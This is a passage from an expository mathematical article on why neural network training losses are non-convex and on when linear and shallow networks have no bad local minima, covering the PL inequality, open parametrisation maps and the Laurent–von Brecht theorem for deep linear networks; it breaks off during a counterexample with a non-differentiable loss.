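# Absence of bad local minima in linear and shallow networks, and the convergence proofs that rest on convexity

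## Why is training non-convex when the loss is convex?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. In the standard design, the input passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant vector, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to every entry. The last layer normally omits the activation. The training loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Training algorithms lower the loss by moving the weights downhill in small steps.

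Downhill search can get stuck at a point that is lowest only in its own neighbourhood. This cannot happen if the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, but a neural network's training loss is almost never convex in the weights. Minimising general non-convex functions is NP-hard in the worst case, so there is probably no fast method that works for all of them. Yet Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) observe in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* that gradient methods routinely get past the troublesome points in practice. This may be partly because the usual losses are convex in the network's outputs. For some simple networks, especially linear networks, which have no activations, this convexity is enough to prove that every local minimum is global. It is also used in the main proofs that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks.

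### The loss as a composition of two maps

Write w for the list of all weights and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for the training examples. Computing the loss takes two steps. The parametrisation map Φ sends w to a function f, the one that the network computes with those weights. A second map R sends f to its average error on the examples:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and L(w) = R(Φ(w)).

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and L is the training loss. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) define the "loss landscape" as the graph of this composition. Function space is the space that contains f, and the function set is the part of it that a given architecture can represent.

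A function F is convex if F(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λF(u) + (1−λ)F(v) for all points u, v and all λ between 0 and 1, so that the graph never rises above a chord. Squared error, ℓ(z, y) = ‖z − y‖²/2, plainly satisfies this in the output z, since its second derivative is the identity matrix. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, takes one more line. The network outputs a score z_k for each class, the scores become probabilities p_k = exp(z_k)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

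ℓ(z, y) = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The first term is linear. The second has curvature Σ p_k v_k² − (Σ p_k v_k)² in the direction v. This is the variance of the numbers v_k under the probabilities p_k, so it is never negative.

Because ℓ is convex in the outputs, R is convex in function space. At each example, the mixture λf + (1−λ)g of two functions outputs the same mixture of their outputs, so the convexity inequality for ℓ holds there, and averaging over the examples preserves it. Petersen and Zech use this argument, which applies regardless of the network's architecture.

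The non-convexity comes from Φ, which maps weights to functions. If Φ is linear, as in linear regression or a model that trains only its last layer, averaging two sets of weights averages the two functions, so L is convex because R is. When two successive layers are trainable, their weights multiply each other and Φ is no longer linear. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) gives the smallest case, a network whose output as a function of its parameters is f(a, b) = ab, which is not convex. If one weight is fixed, the output is linear in the other, and the loss is convex in it.

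A symmetry argument shows that non-convexity extends well beyond this small case. Swapping two hidden neurons in a network with one hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so every global minimum has many reordered copies. If L were convex in the weights, the average of all these copies would also be a global minimum. In that average all hidden neurons are identical, so the network computes a function that a single hidden neuron could compute. Convexity would therefore imply that one hidden neuron can fit the data as well as any number of them.

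The second derivatives locate the non-convexity precisely. For squared error and a single output, with eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i, the matrix of second derivatives of L (the Hessian) splits into two parts:

∇²L = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ),

where ∇ and ∇² denote first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first part comes from the convex loss and never contributes negative curvature. The second multiplies the errors by the curvature of the parametrisation map and can have either sign. It vanishes if the network is linear in its weights, and also wherever the network fits every example exactly. Petersen and Zech draw a heuristic from the split: where the errors are large, the second part tends to dominate, and a point with zero gradient is then less likely to be a minimum. Turning this into a theorem takes strong assumptions about randomness.

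Searching over functions directly would not remove every difficulty. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?* (2019) points out that the usual losses are convex on function space, but the set of functions a network can represent is non-convex. This is because the average of two networks with m hidden neurons each generally needs 2m neurons.

### Minima, saddles and critical points

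A global minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than anywhere else in some neighbourhood of that point. This allows ties, so a point on the flat bottom of a basin counts. A bad local minimum is a local minimum that is not global. Researchers often call it "spurious" or "sub-optimal".

A critical point is a point where the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is zero. A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, so the loss takes both lower and higher values arbitrarily close to it. A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which means the loss curves downwards in some direction. Not all saddles are strict. For example, the function (abc − 1)²/2 has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where all its second derivatives are zero and it decreases in some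 directions only because of the third-order term −abc.

Every local minimum of a convex function F is a global minimum. Suppose w is a local minimum and F(v) < F(w) for some v. By the chord inequality, F is strictly below F(w) at every point after w on the segment from w to v. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to w, so w cannot be a local minimum. If F is differentiable, every critical point is also a global minimum, because F never falls below its tangents and the tangent at a critical point is horizontal.

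This argument fails for L because of the parametrisation map. By the chain rule, the gradient of L is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient of the average loss with respect to the network's outputs on the examples and J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. If g is zero, the gradient of L vanishes and convexity makes the point a global minimum. But the gradient also vanishes when Jᵀ sends a nonzero g to zero. Some change of the outputs would then lower the loss, but no small change of the weights produces it to first order. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same observation for networks that solve differential equations, where the derivative in function space need not be zero at a critical point in the weights. Whether a local minimum in the weights corresponds to one in function space depends on the parametrisation map.

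### Gradient descent and the PL inequality

Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − η∇L(w) with a step size η > 0. As the step size shrinks to zero, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which solves dw/dt = −∇L(w). Proofs are often simpler for the flow because the loss along it obeys dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² and so never increases.

A falling loss may still level off too early. The standard way to exclude this is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PL inequality, which requires, for some constant μ > 0 and all w,

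½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*),

where L* is the lowest value of the loss. The gradient may be small only where the loss is nearly optimal. The exponential rate for gradient flow then takes two lines:

d(L − L*)/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μ(L − L*),

and hence L(w(t)) − L* ≤ exp(−2μt) (L(w(0)) − L*).

Gradient descent with finite steps behaves similarly if the gradient is Lipschitz with some constant β, which limits how quickly it can change. With step size 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), so the PL inequality implies that each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/β. Boris Polyak proved this in 1963. Hamed Karimi, Julie Nutini and Mark Schmidt gave the condition its present name in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016), where they stress that the proof does not assume convexity.

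The PL inequality is weaker than strong convexity, which requires the function to lie above each tangent by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from the point of tangency. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive PL from strong convexity by completing a square. The converse is false. The function x² + 3 sin²x satisfies PL for some μ but is not convex, since its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, drops as low as −4. PL also doesn't require a unique minimum. Least squares with redundant features satisfies it despite having infinitely many solutions. PL does imply that every critical point is a global minimum, because when the gradient on the left side of the inequality is zero, the gap on the right must also be zero.

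Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) state in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, that standard neural network training losses cannot satisfy PL over the whole weight space, because they have critical points that are not global minima. PL can still hold within a region, and much of the convergence theory consists of showing that training stays inside such a region. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt also report the optimisation researcher Francis Bach's objection that the PL constant μ may be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, the exponential guarantee is worse than the slower rate already known for convex functions.

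### The smallest example

A linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output has two weights and computes the function x ↦ abx. With a single example, input 1 and target 1, the squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

In function space, the only unknown is the slope p = ab, and the loss (p − 1)²/2 is a convex parabola. In terms of the weights, the loss is L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2, and its global minima form the two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches and both have loss 0, but their midpoint, the origin, has loss 1/2. A convex function's value at a midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two endpoints, which is 0 here, so L is not convex.

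The gradient of L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2 is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), which is zero only at the origin and on the hyperbola ab = 1. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle. Moving from the origin to (ε, ε) lowers the loss to (1 − ε²)²/2 for small ε, and moving to (ε, −ε) raises it to (1 + ε²)²/2. Every other critical point is a global minimum, so L has no bad local minimum.

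This example shows both causes of non-convexity described above. At slope p = 0 the parabola has derivative −1, so the function x ↦ 0 is not a critical point in function space. The origin is a critical point in parameter space only because the derivatives of ab with respect to a and b are both zero there. Those zero derivatives also make the first part of the Hessian vanish at the origin, leaving the second part, which is the error, −1, times the curvature of ab. On the hyperbola the error is zero, so only the first part remains, with eigenvalues 0 along the hyperbola and a² + b² across it.

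As Lejay and colleagues describe, the loss is below 1/2 exactly where 0 < ab < 2. This region has two separate pieces, one around each branch of the hyperbola. Any path from one branch to the other must cross a coordinate axis, where the loss equals 1/2. Training doesn't need to cross this barrier to reach a global minimum, because there are global minima on both sides.

Here ½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L, so the PL inequality holds with constant μ wherever a² + b² ≥ μ, and fails at the origin. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, express this as an exact rate, with the loss shrinking at 2(a² + b²) times its current value. On the hyperbola of minima a² + b² is at least 2, so close to any minimum the rate is about 4 or more. Further away, the rate can be bounded using the difference c = a² − b², which stays constant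 along the flow, because a² + b² is never less than |c|. Gradient flow from any starting point with a² ≠ b² therefore converges to a global minimum at an exponential rate of at least 2|c|.

Starting points with a² = b² lie on two diagonal lines, which Wendin and Altafini (2025) treat separately in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. On the line a = b, every starting point except the origin flows to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). On the line a = −b, every starting point converges to the saddle at the origin. This second line has zero area, so a random starting point misses it with probability one, but one close to it can spend a long time near the origin.

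### Two questions

PL guarantees that every critical point is a global minimum. The example satisfies a weaker property, that every local minimum is a global minimum, so an algorithm must still avoid the saddles. *Geometry of linearized neural networks* (2016), a post on a Princeton optimisation blog, distinguishes these two properties.

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) similarly splits the error that remains after training into two parts. The first is the gap between the loss when training stops and the loss it would reach if it ran forever. The second is the gap between that limit and the global minimum. If the limit is a local minimum and there are no bad local minima, the second gap is zero, but the first may still be large.

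Whether the loss has a bad local minimum depends only on the shape of the surface. Whether gradient descent reaches a global minimum, and how fast, also depends on the starting point and the step size, so the two questions need different kinds of proof. The two-weight network has no bad local minima, and gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start, at a rate that depends on the start. For larger networks, a good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other. Descent can be very slow on a surface without bad local minima, and Sun and colleagues describe extremely wide networks for which gradient descent provably reaches a global minimum by avoiding the regions where bad local minima may lie.

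## When does a local minimum in the weights correspond to one in function space?

The training loss is L(w) = R(Φ(w)), where the parametrisation map Φ takes the weights w to the function the network computes, and R is that function's average error. Because R is convex, L has no bad local minima if two conditions hold. First, the set of functions that the network can compute must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture λf + (1−λ)g of its members. Second, whenever w is a local minimum of L, Φ(w) must be a local minimum of R on this set. Each local minimum of L then gives a local minimum of a convex function on a convex set. By the chord argument, this is a global minimum on the set, so no other weights achieve a lower loss.

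The converse always holds because Φ is continuous. Any weights that represent a local minimum in the function set are a local minimum of L, so the parametrisation can add local minima but not remove them.

### Open maps

Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, prove that a local minimum at w maps to a local minimum at Φ(w) for every continuous cost exactly when Φ, the map from weights to functions, is open at w. This means that Φ sends every neighbourhood of w onto a neighbourhood of Φ(w) in the function set, so every function in the set that is close enough to Φ(w) has weights close to w.

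If Φ is open at w and w is a local minimum of L, then Φ(w) is a local minimum of R on the function set. To prove this, let U be a neighbourhood of w on which L(v) ≥ L(w). Since Φ is open at w, every function g in the function set that is close enough to Φ(w) equals Φ(v) for some v in U, so R(g) = L(v) ≥ L(w) = R(Φ(w)).

Levin and colleagues prove the converse in general, and the cost in their proof can even be smooth. If the cost only has to be continuous, a short construction works. When Φ is not open at w, there is a closed ball B around w whose image Φ(B) misses some functions in the function set arbitrarily close to Φ(w). The image is compact, so each missed function lies at a positive distance from it. Let the cost of a function be minus its distance from Φ(B). All weights in B then have cost zero, which makes w a local minimum, but the missed functions have negative cost, so Φ(w) is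 not a local minimum in function space. This cost is constructed for the particular map Φ and is usually not convex, so a failure of openness does not show that squared error or cross-entropy has a bad local minimum.

The network with two weights, Φ(a, b) = ab, satisfies both conditions. Its function set contains every real slope, so it is a line, which is convex. The map is open even at the origin, where its derivatives vanish, because small weights produce every small slope, positive if their signs match and negative if they differ. Every loss that is convex in the slope therefore has no bad local minima in the weights, as already shown for (ab − 1)²/2.

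Levin and colleagues use the nodal cubic to show how this correspondence can fail. This is the plane curve x₂² = x₁²(x₁ + 1), which crosses itself at the origin. The map t ↦ (t² − 1, t³ − t) traces the curve and reaches the origin twice, at t = −1 and t = 1. Values of t near −1 cover only one of the two strands that cross there, so the map is not open at −1. The linear cost −x₁ − x₂ becomes (1 − t)(1 + t)², which is zero at t = −1 and positive nearby, so t = −1 is a local minimum. But on the other strand the cost falls below zero as soon as t exceeds 1, so the origin is not a local minimum on the curve.

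Openness can fail even when the function set is convex. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs computes x ↦ W₂W₁x, and its function set contains all 2×2 matrices. Take W₂ = diag(1, 0) and W₁ = diag(0, 1), whose product is zero. For nearby weights, write (p, q) and (r, s) for the rows of W₂, and (t, u) and (v, z) for those of W₁. Here p and z are close to 1 and the other entries are close to 0. Multiplying out shows that the entries mᵢⱼ of the product satisfy

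m₂₁ = (r/p) m₁₁ + (v/z) m₂₂ − (rv/pz) m₁₂.

All three coefficients are small, so m₂₁ cannot be nonzero while the other three entries are zero. Nearby weights therefore cannot produce some matrices arbitrarily close to zero, so the map is not open at this point.

Whether this creates a bad local minimum depends on the loss. Suppose the target matrix has m₂₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The sum of absolute errors, |m₁₁| + |m₁₂| + |m₂₂| + |m₂₁ − 1|, equals 1 at these weights. By the identity above, it is at least 1 at all nearby weights, but its global minimum is 0, so this loss has a bad local minimum in the weights even though it is convex in the matrix. Under squared error, the same weights are a saddle. Setting r = t = ε for small nonzero ε gives m₁₁ = ε and m₂₁ = ε², and half the sum of squared errors falls from 1/2 to (1 − ε² + ε⁴)/2.

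### Second-order critical points

Unlike the absolute error, the squared error has no kinks. For smooth costs, Levin and colleagues study a weaker property that can take the place of openness. It requires every second-order critical point of L to map to a stationary function, for every twice-differentiable cost. A second-order critical point is a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and every local minimum of a twice-differentiable loss is one. A function is stationary if no direction within the function set lowers the cost to first order.

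If the function set is convex, as the whole space is, every stationary function of a differentiable convex cost is a global minimum. The property then implies that every critical point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle, which is stronger than the absence of bad local minima.

A product of two matrices has this property everywhere. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the cost with respect to the entries of W₂W₁, and suppose that W₂h = 0 for some unit vector h. Pick any vectors u and v, add τδuhᵀ to W₂ and add (τ/δ)hvᵀ to W₁, where τ and δ are small numbers. Since W₂h = 0, the product changes by

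τδ uhᵀW₁ + τ² uvᵀ.

At a critical point, the part proportional to τ has no first-order effect on the cost, and its second-order effect is proportional to τ²δ². For small enough δ, the change in cost is therefore close to τ²uᵀGv. At a second-order critical point, uᵀGv cannot be negative for any u and v. Replacing u by −u reverses its sign, so it must be zero for all u and v, which means that G = 0 and the product is stationary among all matrices. The same argument works if hᵀW₁ = 0 for some unit vector h. If neither kind of vector exists, small changes to the weights reach every first-order direction in the function set, so any critical point maps to a stationary function.

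With three or more factors, the property fails in general. If three factors are zero, every term in the first and second derivatives of the product contains a zero factor, so the gradient and Hessian of L are zero whatever the cost. For example, the origin is a second-order critical point of (abc − 1)²/2, although the corresponding slope, abc = 0, is not stationary. Levin and colleagues conclude that guarantees for algorithms that find second-order critical points of deeper linear networks must use the structure of the particular loss.

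Neither openness nor the second-order property implies the other. The map (a, b, c) ↦ abc is open everywhere but lacks the second-order property at the origin. The map that multiplies two 2×2 matrices has the second-order property everywhere but is not open at some points.

### Pure and spurious critical points

Both properties concern critical points that the parametrisation creates, which Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) call spurious in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*. A critical point w of L is pure if Φ(w) is a critical point of R restricted to the function set, and spurious otherwise. The function set must be smooth near Φ(w) for this definition to make sense. A pure critical point reflects the shape of the function set, so all weights that represent the same function are critical too.

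A spurious critical point may no longer be critical when different weights represent the same function. For the loss (ab − 1)²/2, the weights (0, 0) and (1, 0) both represent the zero function. The gradient is zero at (0, 0) but equals (0, −1) at (1, 0), so the origin is a spurious critical point.

If the differential of Φ at w has full rank, w cannot be a spurious critical point of L. The differential is the linear map that sends a small change in the weights to the resulting first-order change in the function. It has full rank if it reaches every direction tangent to the function set. At a critical point of L, the derivative of R is zero in every direction the differential reaches. With full rank, these are all the tangent directions, so the critical point is pure. Levin and colleagues show that Φ is then also open at w, provided the function set is smooth near Φ(w).

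The origin in the example above is spurious but is a saddle, so "spurious" here does not have its common meaning of "bad local minimum". Trager and colleagues prove that, in linear networks with a smooth convex loss, every bad local minimum is pure. Their proof uses the fact that a critical point w is a saddle if weights arbitrarily close to it represent the same function but are not critical. If w were a local minimum, nearby weights with the same loss would also be local minima, and hence critical. The same reasoning rules out a local maximum. The origin in the example meets this condition, as the weights (ε, 0) show.

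### Finite nonlinear networks

Networks with nonlinear activations generally violate both conditions of the convexity argument. The simplest case is a network with a single hidden ReLU, the activation max(0, z). It can compute max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but not their average, |x|/2. That average slopes on both sides of zero, while the network's output is constant on one side of its kink.

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that for any fixed architecture with at least one hidden layer and a locally Lipschitz activation, the set of functions the network can represent is convex only if the activation is a polynomial. Their proof uses the centres of this set, which are the members whose line segments to all other members stay in the set. The number of linearly independent centres is at most the number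 of parameters. In a convex set every member is a centre, so a convex function set could contain only finitely many linearly independent functions. With a non-polynomial activation, the set contains infinitely many. A polynomial activation doesn't guarantee convexity either. With one input, one output and the activation zᵐ, a network with one hidden layer has a convex function set only if it has at least m hidden neurons.

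Petersen and colleagues show that for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks, no fixed error tolerance is large enough to cover every average of two networks. If an average lies at a distance d from the function set, multiplying both networks' outputs by k gives an average at distance kd, because the set contains all multiples of its members.

Petersen and colleagues prove that the map from weights to functions is not open for networks with one output, at least three neurons in the first hidden layer and a Lipschitz activation that is not a straight line. They measure the distance between functions by their largest difference on a bounded region. The proof constructs functions that shrink uniformly to zero while their steepest slopes grow without limit. Bounded weights allow only bounded slopes, so any weights that represent these functions must also grow without limit. Some functions arbitrarily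 close to the zero function therefore cannot be represented by weights near zero.

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give an explicit version with two inputs and two hidden ReLUs:

g_k(x) = k max(0, kx₁) − k max(0, kx₁ − x₂/k²).

On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, g_k is at most 1/k in absolute value. In the thin region where only the first neuron is active, g_k has slope k².

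By the theorem on open maps, some smooth cost therefore has a local minimum in the weights that is not one in the function set. That cost need not be a usual training loss, so a bad local minimum for squared error requires a separate example. Berner and colleagues give one with a single ReLU neuron, c max(0, a·x), and two training examples. The first input has x₂ > |x₁| and target 0, and the second has x₁ > |x₂| and target 1. At a = (−1, 0) and c = 0, the neuron outputs zero on both. If each weight changes by less than 1/2, the neuron stays inactive on the second example, so the error there cannot fall, and the error on the first is already zero. Yet a = (1, −1) with a suitable c fits both examples exactly, so the original weights are a bad local minimum. The zero function is not a local minimum in the function set, because for large k the function (1/k) max(0, x₁ − x₂) has a lower loss and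 is arbitrarily close to zero.

A nonconvex function set is sometimes harmless, because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs on the examples. Trager and colleagues point out that a network with many more parameters than examples can be expected to produce every possible list of outputs. These lists form a vector space, which is convex, so every critical point that is not a global minimum is spurious.

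Openness may still fail in this setting. In the example with two training inputs, two hidden ReLUs can produce every pair of outputs, because each neuron can respond to one input and not the other. But if both neurons have a = (−1, 0) and c = 0, the output on the second input stays at zero for all nearby weights, and the bad local minimum remains.

Petersen and colleagues also conclude that convergence to optimal weights can be slow even without bad local minima. A network's loss may be close to optimal while its weights are far from any optimal weights, and small errors tend to produce small gradient steps.

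### Restricting the weights

Berner and colleagues recover part of the correspondence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by restricting the weights. They use a quantitative form of openness called inverse stability. On a set Ω of allowed weights, it requires constants s and α such that, for every w in Ω and every function g that Ω can represent, some weights v in Ω satisfy

Φ(v) = g and ‖v − w‖ ≤ s‖g − Φ(w)‖^α.

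If w is a local minimum within radius r in Ω, then Φ(w) is a local minimum within radius (r/s)^(1/α) among the functions that Ω represents. The proof is the same as that of the easy direction for open maps, but with explicit distances.

To exclude steep functions such as g_k, Berner and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference between the gradients of two functions. The single inactive ReLU above still fails under this measure, because its incoming weights are large and its outgoing weight is zero. Two neurons with the same direction can also cause failures. Together they can represent 2 max(0, x₁), but adding (1/k) max(0, x₂) forces one of them to turn to a new direction, however large k is. Neurons with opposite directions cause similar failures.

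The allowed set excludes all of these cases. For each neuron, the largest absolute incoming weight must equal the largest absolute outgoing weight, and no two active neurons may point in the same direction. The network also receives two constant inputs, 1 and −1, instead of using bias terms. Each neuron must give both inputs positive weight, so no two neurons can point in opposite directions. On this set, inverse stability holds with s = 4 and α = 1/2, and a local minimum of radius r in the weights becomes one of radius at least r²/16 in function space. With one extra hidden neuron, the restricted network can still represent every function the original could, so the best attainable loss does not get worse.

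The restricted function set is still not convex, so these local minima need not be global. Berner and colleagues bound how bad they can be by adding a constraint that keeps the functions in a compact class. A wide enough network can then closely approximate the mixture of a local minimum and any better function. If inverse stability also holds under the added constraint, with constants that do not depend on width, every local minimum of radius at least r has a loss within ε of the best once the network is wide enough. The necessary width depends on r, ε and the class of functions, but not on the number of training examples. The restriction has been proved to give these constants only for networks with one hidden layer. In deeper ReLU networks, each layer can discard part of its input, which creates further degeneracies.

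## Why do wide enough linear networks have no bad local minima?

A linear network meets the first of the two conditions, a convex function set, when its hidden layers are wide enough. It does not always meet the second, because the map that multiplies the weight matrices together is not open everywhere. The previous section gave a point where this creates a bad local minimum for the sum of absolute errors. Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, prove that wide enough linear networks have no bad local minima when the convex loss is also differentiable.

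### The theorem

A linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, Wₕ computes x ↦ Ax, where A = Wₕ⋯W₁. It has d₀ inputs, dₕ outputs and hidden layers of widths d₁, …, dₕ₋₁. The average error R depends on the weights only through A, so the training loss is L = R(Wₕ⋯W₁).

Every local minimum of L is a global minimum under the theorem's two assumptions. The first is that the loss on each example is a convex and differentiable function of the outputs. The second is that the hidden layers are either all at least as wide as the input layer or all at least as wide as the output layer.

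Squared error, logistic loss and cross-entropy all satisfy the first assumption. A classifier satisfies the second if each hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes, and a network with a single output always does. The theorem holds for any training examples and any number of layers. Earlier theorems, starting with Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik's in 1989, allow narrower hidden layers but apply only to squared error.

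The width assumption lets the network represent every dₕ × d₀ matrix A. If the input layer is the narrowest, the hidden layers can pass the input values along unchanged, and the last matrix can apply A. If the output layer is the narrowest, the first matrix can apply A, and the others can pass the result along. The set of functions the network can represent is therefore a vector space, which is convex, and the lowest possible loss is the same as for a model that trains A directly. With squared error, that model is ordinary linear regression. The extra layers add no new functions, so it remains only to check whether they add bad local minima.

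Laurent and von Brecht deduce the theorem from a more general result that does not need convexity. Write G for the gradient of R at A, which is the matrix of derivatives of R with respect to the entries of A. For squared error,

G = (1/n) Σᵢ (Axᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

and G = 0 is the usual equation for the least-squares solution. The general result is that, under the width assumption, G = 0 at every local minimum of L, for any differentiable R. If R is also convex, G = 0 implies that A is a global minimum, which proves the theorem.

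The theorem holds vacuously when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. The cross-entropy then keeps falling towards zero as the scores grow, but no A makes it exactly zero. G is therefore never zero, so L has no local minima, not even global ones.

### The gradient in each layer

To find the gradient with respect to Wₖ, split the product around it. Let Aₖ = Wₖ⋯W₁ be the product of the first k matrices and Bₖ = Wₕ⋯Wₖ₊₁ the product of the rest, with A₀ and Bₕ equal to the identity matrix. Adding a small matrix E to Wₖ changes A by BₖEAₖ₋₁. To first order, R changes by the sum of the entries of G times the corresponding entries of BₖEAₖ₋₁. This equals the sum of the entries of BₖᵀGAₖ₋₁ᵀ times those of E, so the gradient of L with respect to Wₖ is

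BₖᵀGAₖ₋₁ᵀ.

At a critical point, all h of these matrices are zero. This does not immediately imply G = 0, because a product of nonzero matrices can be zero.

When the network has a single output, B₁ and G are row vectors, and the first-layer gradient B₁ᵀG contains every product of an entry of B₁ with an entry of G. At a critical point, all these products are zero. If A = B₁W₁ is not zero, then B₁ is not zero, so G must be zero. Trager and colleagues conclude that, for a smooth convex loss and one output, every critical point is a global minimum unless the network computes the zero function.

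### The easy case

Suppose the input layer is no wider than the output layer, so every layer has at least d₀ neurons. The opposite case follows by transposing all the matrices and reversing their order, which swaps the roles of input and output.

The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is GAₕ₋₁ᵀ. If it is zero, then its transpose, Aₕ₋₁Gᵀ, is also zero, so Aₕ₋₁ sends every column of Gᵀ to zero. The kernel of Aₕ₋₁ is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. If this kernel is trivial, meaning that it contains only the zero vector, then every column of Gᵀ is zero, and therefore G = 0.

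If the kernel is trivial, different inputs produce different vectors in the last hidden layer, and the last matrix Wₕ can map those vectors to the outputs of any linear function. With the other layers fixed, training Wₕ is a convex problem, and its solutions achieve a loss as low as any choice of A. Every critical point is then a global minimum, not just every local minimum.

Trager and colleagues show that the differential of the product map in a wide enough network has full rank exactly when, for every hidden layer k, either Aₖ has a trivial kernel or Bₖ can produce every output vector. At a critical point where this condition holds, G = 0 for every smooth loss. The easy case meets the condition because if Aₕ₋₁ has a trivial kernel, so does every earlier product.

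### The hard case

Now suppose that Aₕ₋₁ sends some nonzero input to zero. Let k be the first layer at which this happens, so that Aₖ has a nontrivial kernel but Aₖ₋₁ does not. The proof then has four steps.

**Find an unused direction in each later hidden layer.** The rank of Aₖ is less than d₀, because its kernel is nontrivial, and multiplying by further matrices cannot raise the rank. For every hidden layer j from k onwards, the vectors that inputs can produce in that layer therefore span fewer than d₀ dimensions. The layer has at least d₀ neurons, so some unit vector uⱼ is perpendicular to all of them:

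uⱼᵀAⱼ = 0.

**Change the weights without changing A.** For each such j, replace Wⱼ₊₁ by

Wⱼ₊₁′ = Wⱼ₊₁ + δvuⱼᵀ,

where δ is a small number and v is any unit vector. Both can differ from layer to layer. The added term only affects vectors with a component along uⱼ, and no input produces one. In symbols, Wⱼ₊₁′Aⱼ = Wⱼ₊₁Aⱼ, so the product of the first j + 1 matrices stays the same. All the matrices after Wₖ can change in this way at once, and A does not change.

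**The new weights are also a local minimum.** They have the same loss as the original ones because A is unchanged. If no weights within distance r of the original ones have a lower loss, and the new weights are within r/2 of the original ones, then no weights within r/2 of the new ones have a lower loss. All the layer gradients at the new weights are therefore zero.

**Combine the gradient equations.** Changing the weights has not changed G, which depends only on A, or Aₖ₋₁, which involves only earlier layers. At all the new weights, the gradient in layer k therefore gives

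Aₖ₋₁GᵀWₕ′⋯Wₖ₊₁′ = 0.

Since Aₖ₋₁ has a trivial kernel, the rest of the product must be zero:

GᵀWₕ′⋯Wₖ₊₁′ = 0.

This holds both when Wₖ₊₁′ is the original Wₖ₊₁ and when it is Wₖ₊₁ + δvuₖᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by δ leaves

GᵀWₕ′⋯Wₖ₊₂′vuₖᵀ = 0.

Because uₖ is not zero, GᵀWₕ′⋯Wₖ₊₂′v = 0 for every unit vector v, so GᵀWₕ′⋯Wₖ₊₂′ = 0. This removes one factor from the product, and repeating the argument removes the others one by one, leaving Gᵀ = 0.

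The loss (abc − 1)²/2, whose gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin, shows why this works at any depth. Moving b and c from zero to a small nonzero δ while a stays at zero leaves the loss unchanged, but the derivative with respect to a becomes bc(abc − 1) = −δ². If the origin were a local minimum, nearby points with the same loss would be local minima too, and this derivative would be zero. The origin is therefore not a local minimum.

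Levin and colleagues found that the second-order property fails for three or more factors. This does not affect the proof, because it uses more than the derivatives at a single point. No point in some neighbourhood of a local minimum has lower loss, and this gives gradient equations at many nearby points. The proof needs only first derivatives.

The proof relies on the width of the hidden layers to guarantee unused directions. For example, if a network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs, and W₁ is the row (1, 0), then the second input is lost. The hidden layer has only one dimension, which the first input already uses, so there is no unused direction and the argument does not apply.

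### Why the loss must be differentiable

Laurent and von Brecht show that the theorem fails for some convex losses with kinks. Their example has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs. W₁ is a single number and W₂ is a column of two numbers, so the product W₂W₁ is a point (x, y) in the plane. The loss is

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1.

The first term is the absolute error for a target of 0, and the second is the hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers. Subtracting 1 just makes the loss zero at the origin. The global minimum is −1, reached at W₁ = 1 and W₂ = (0, 1).

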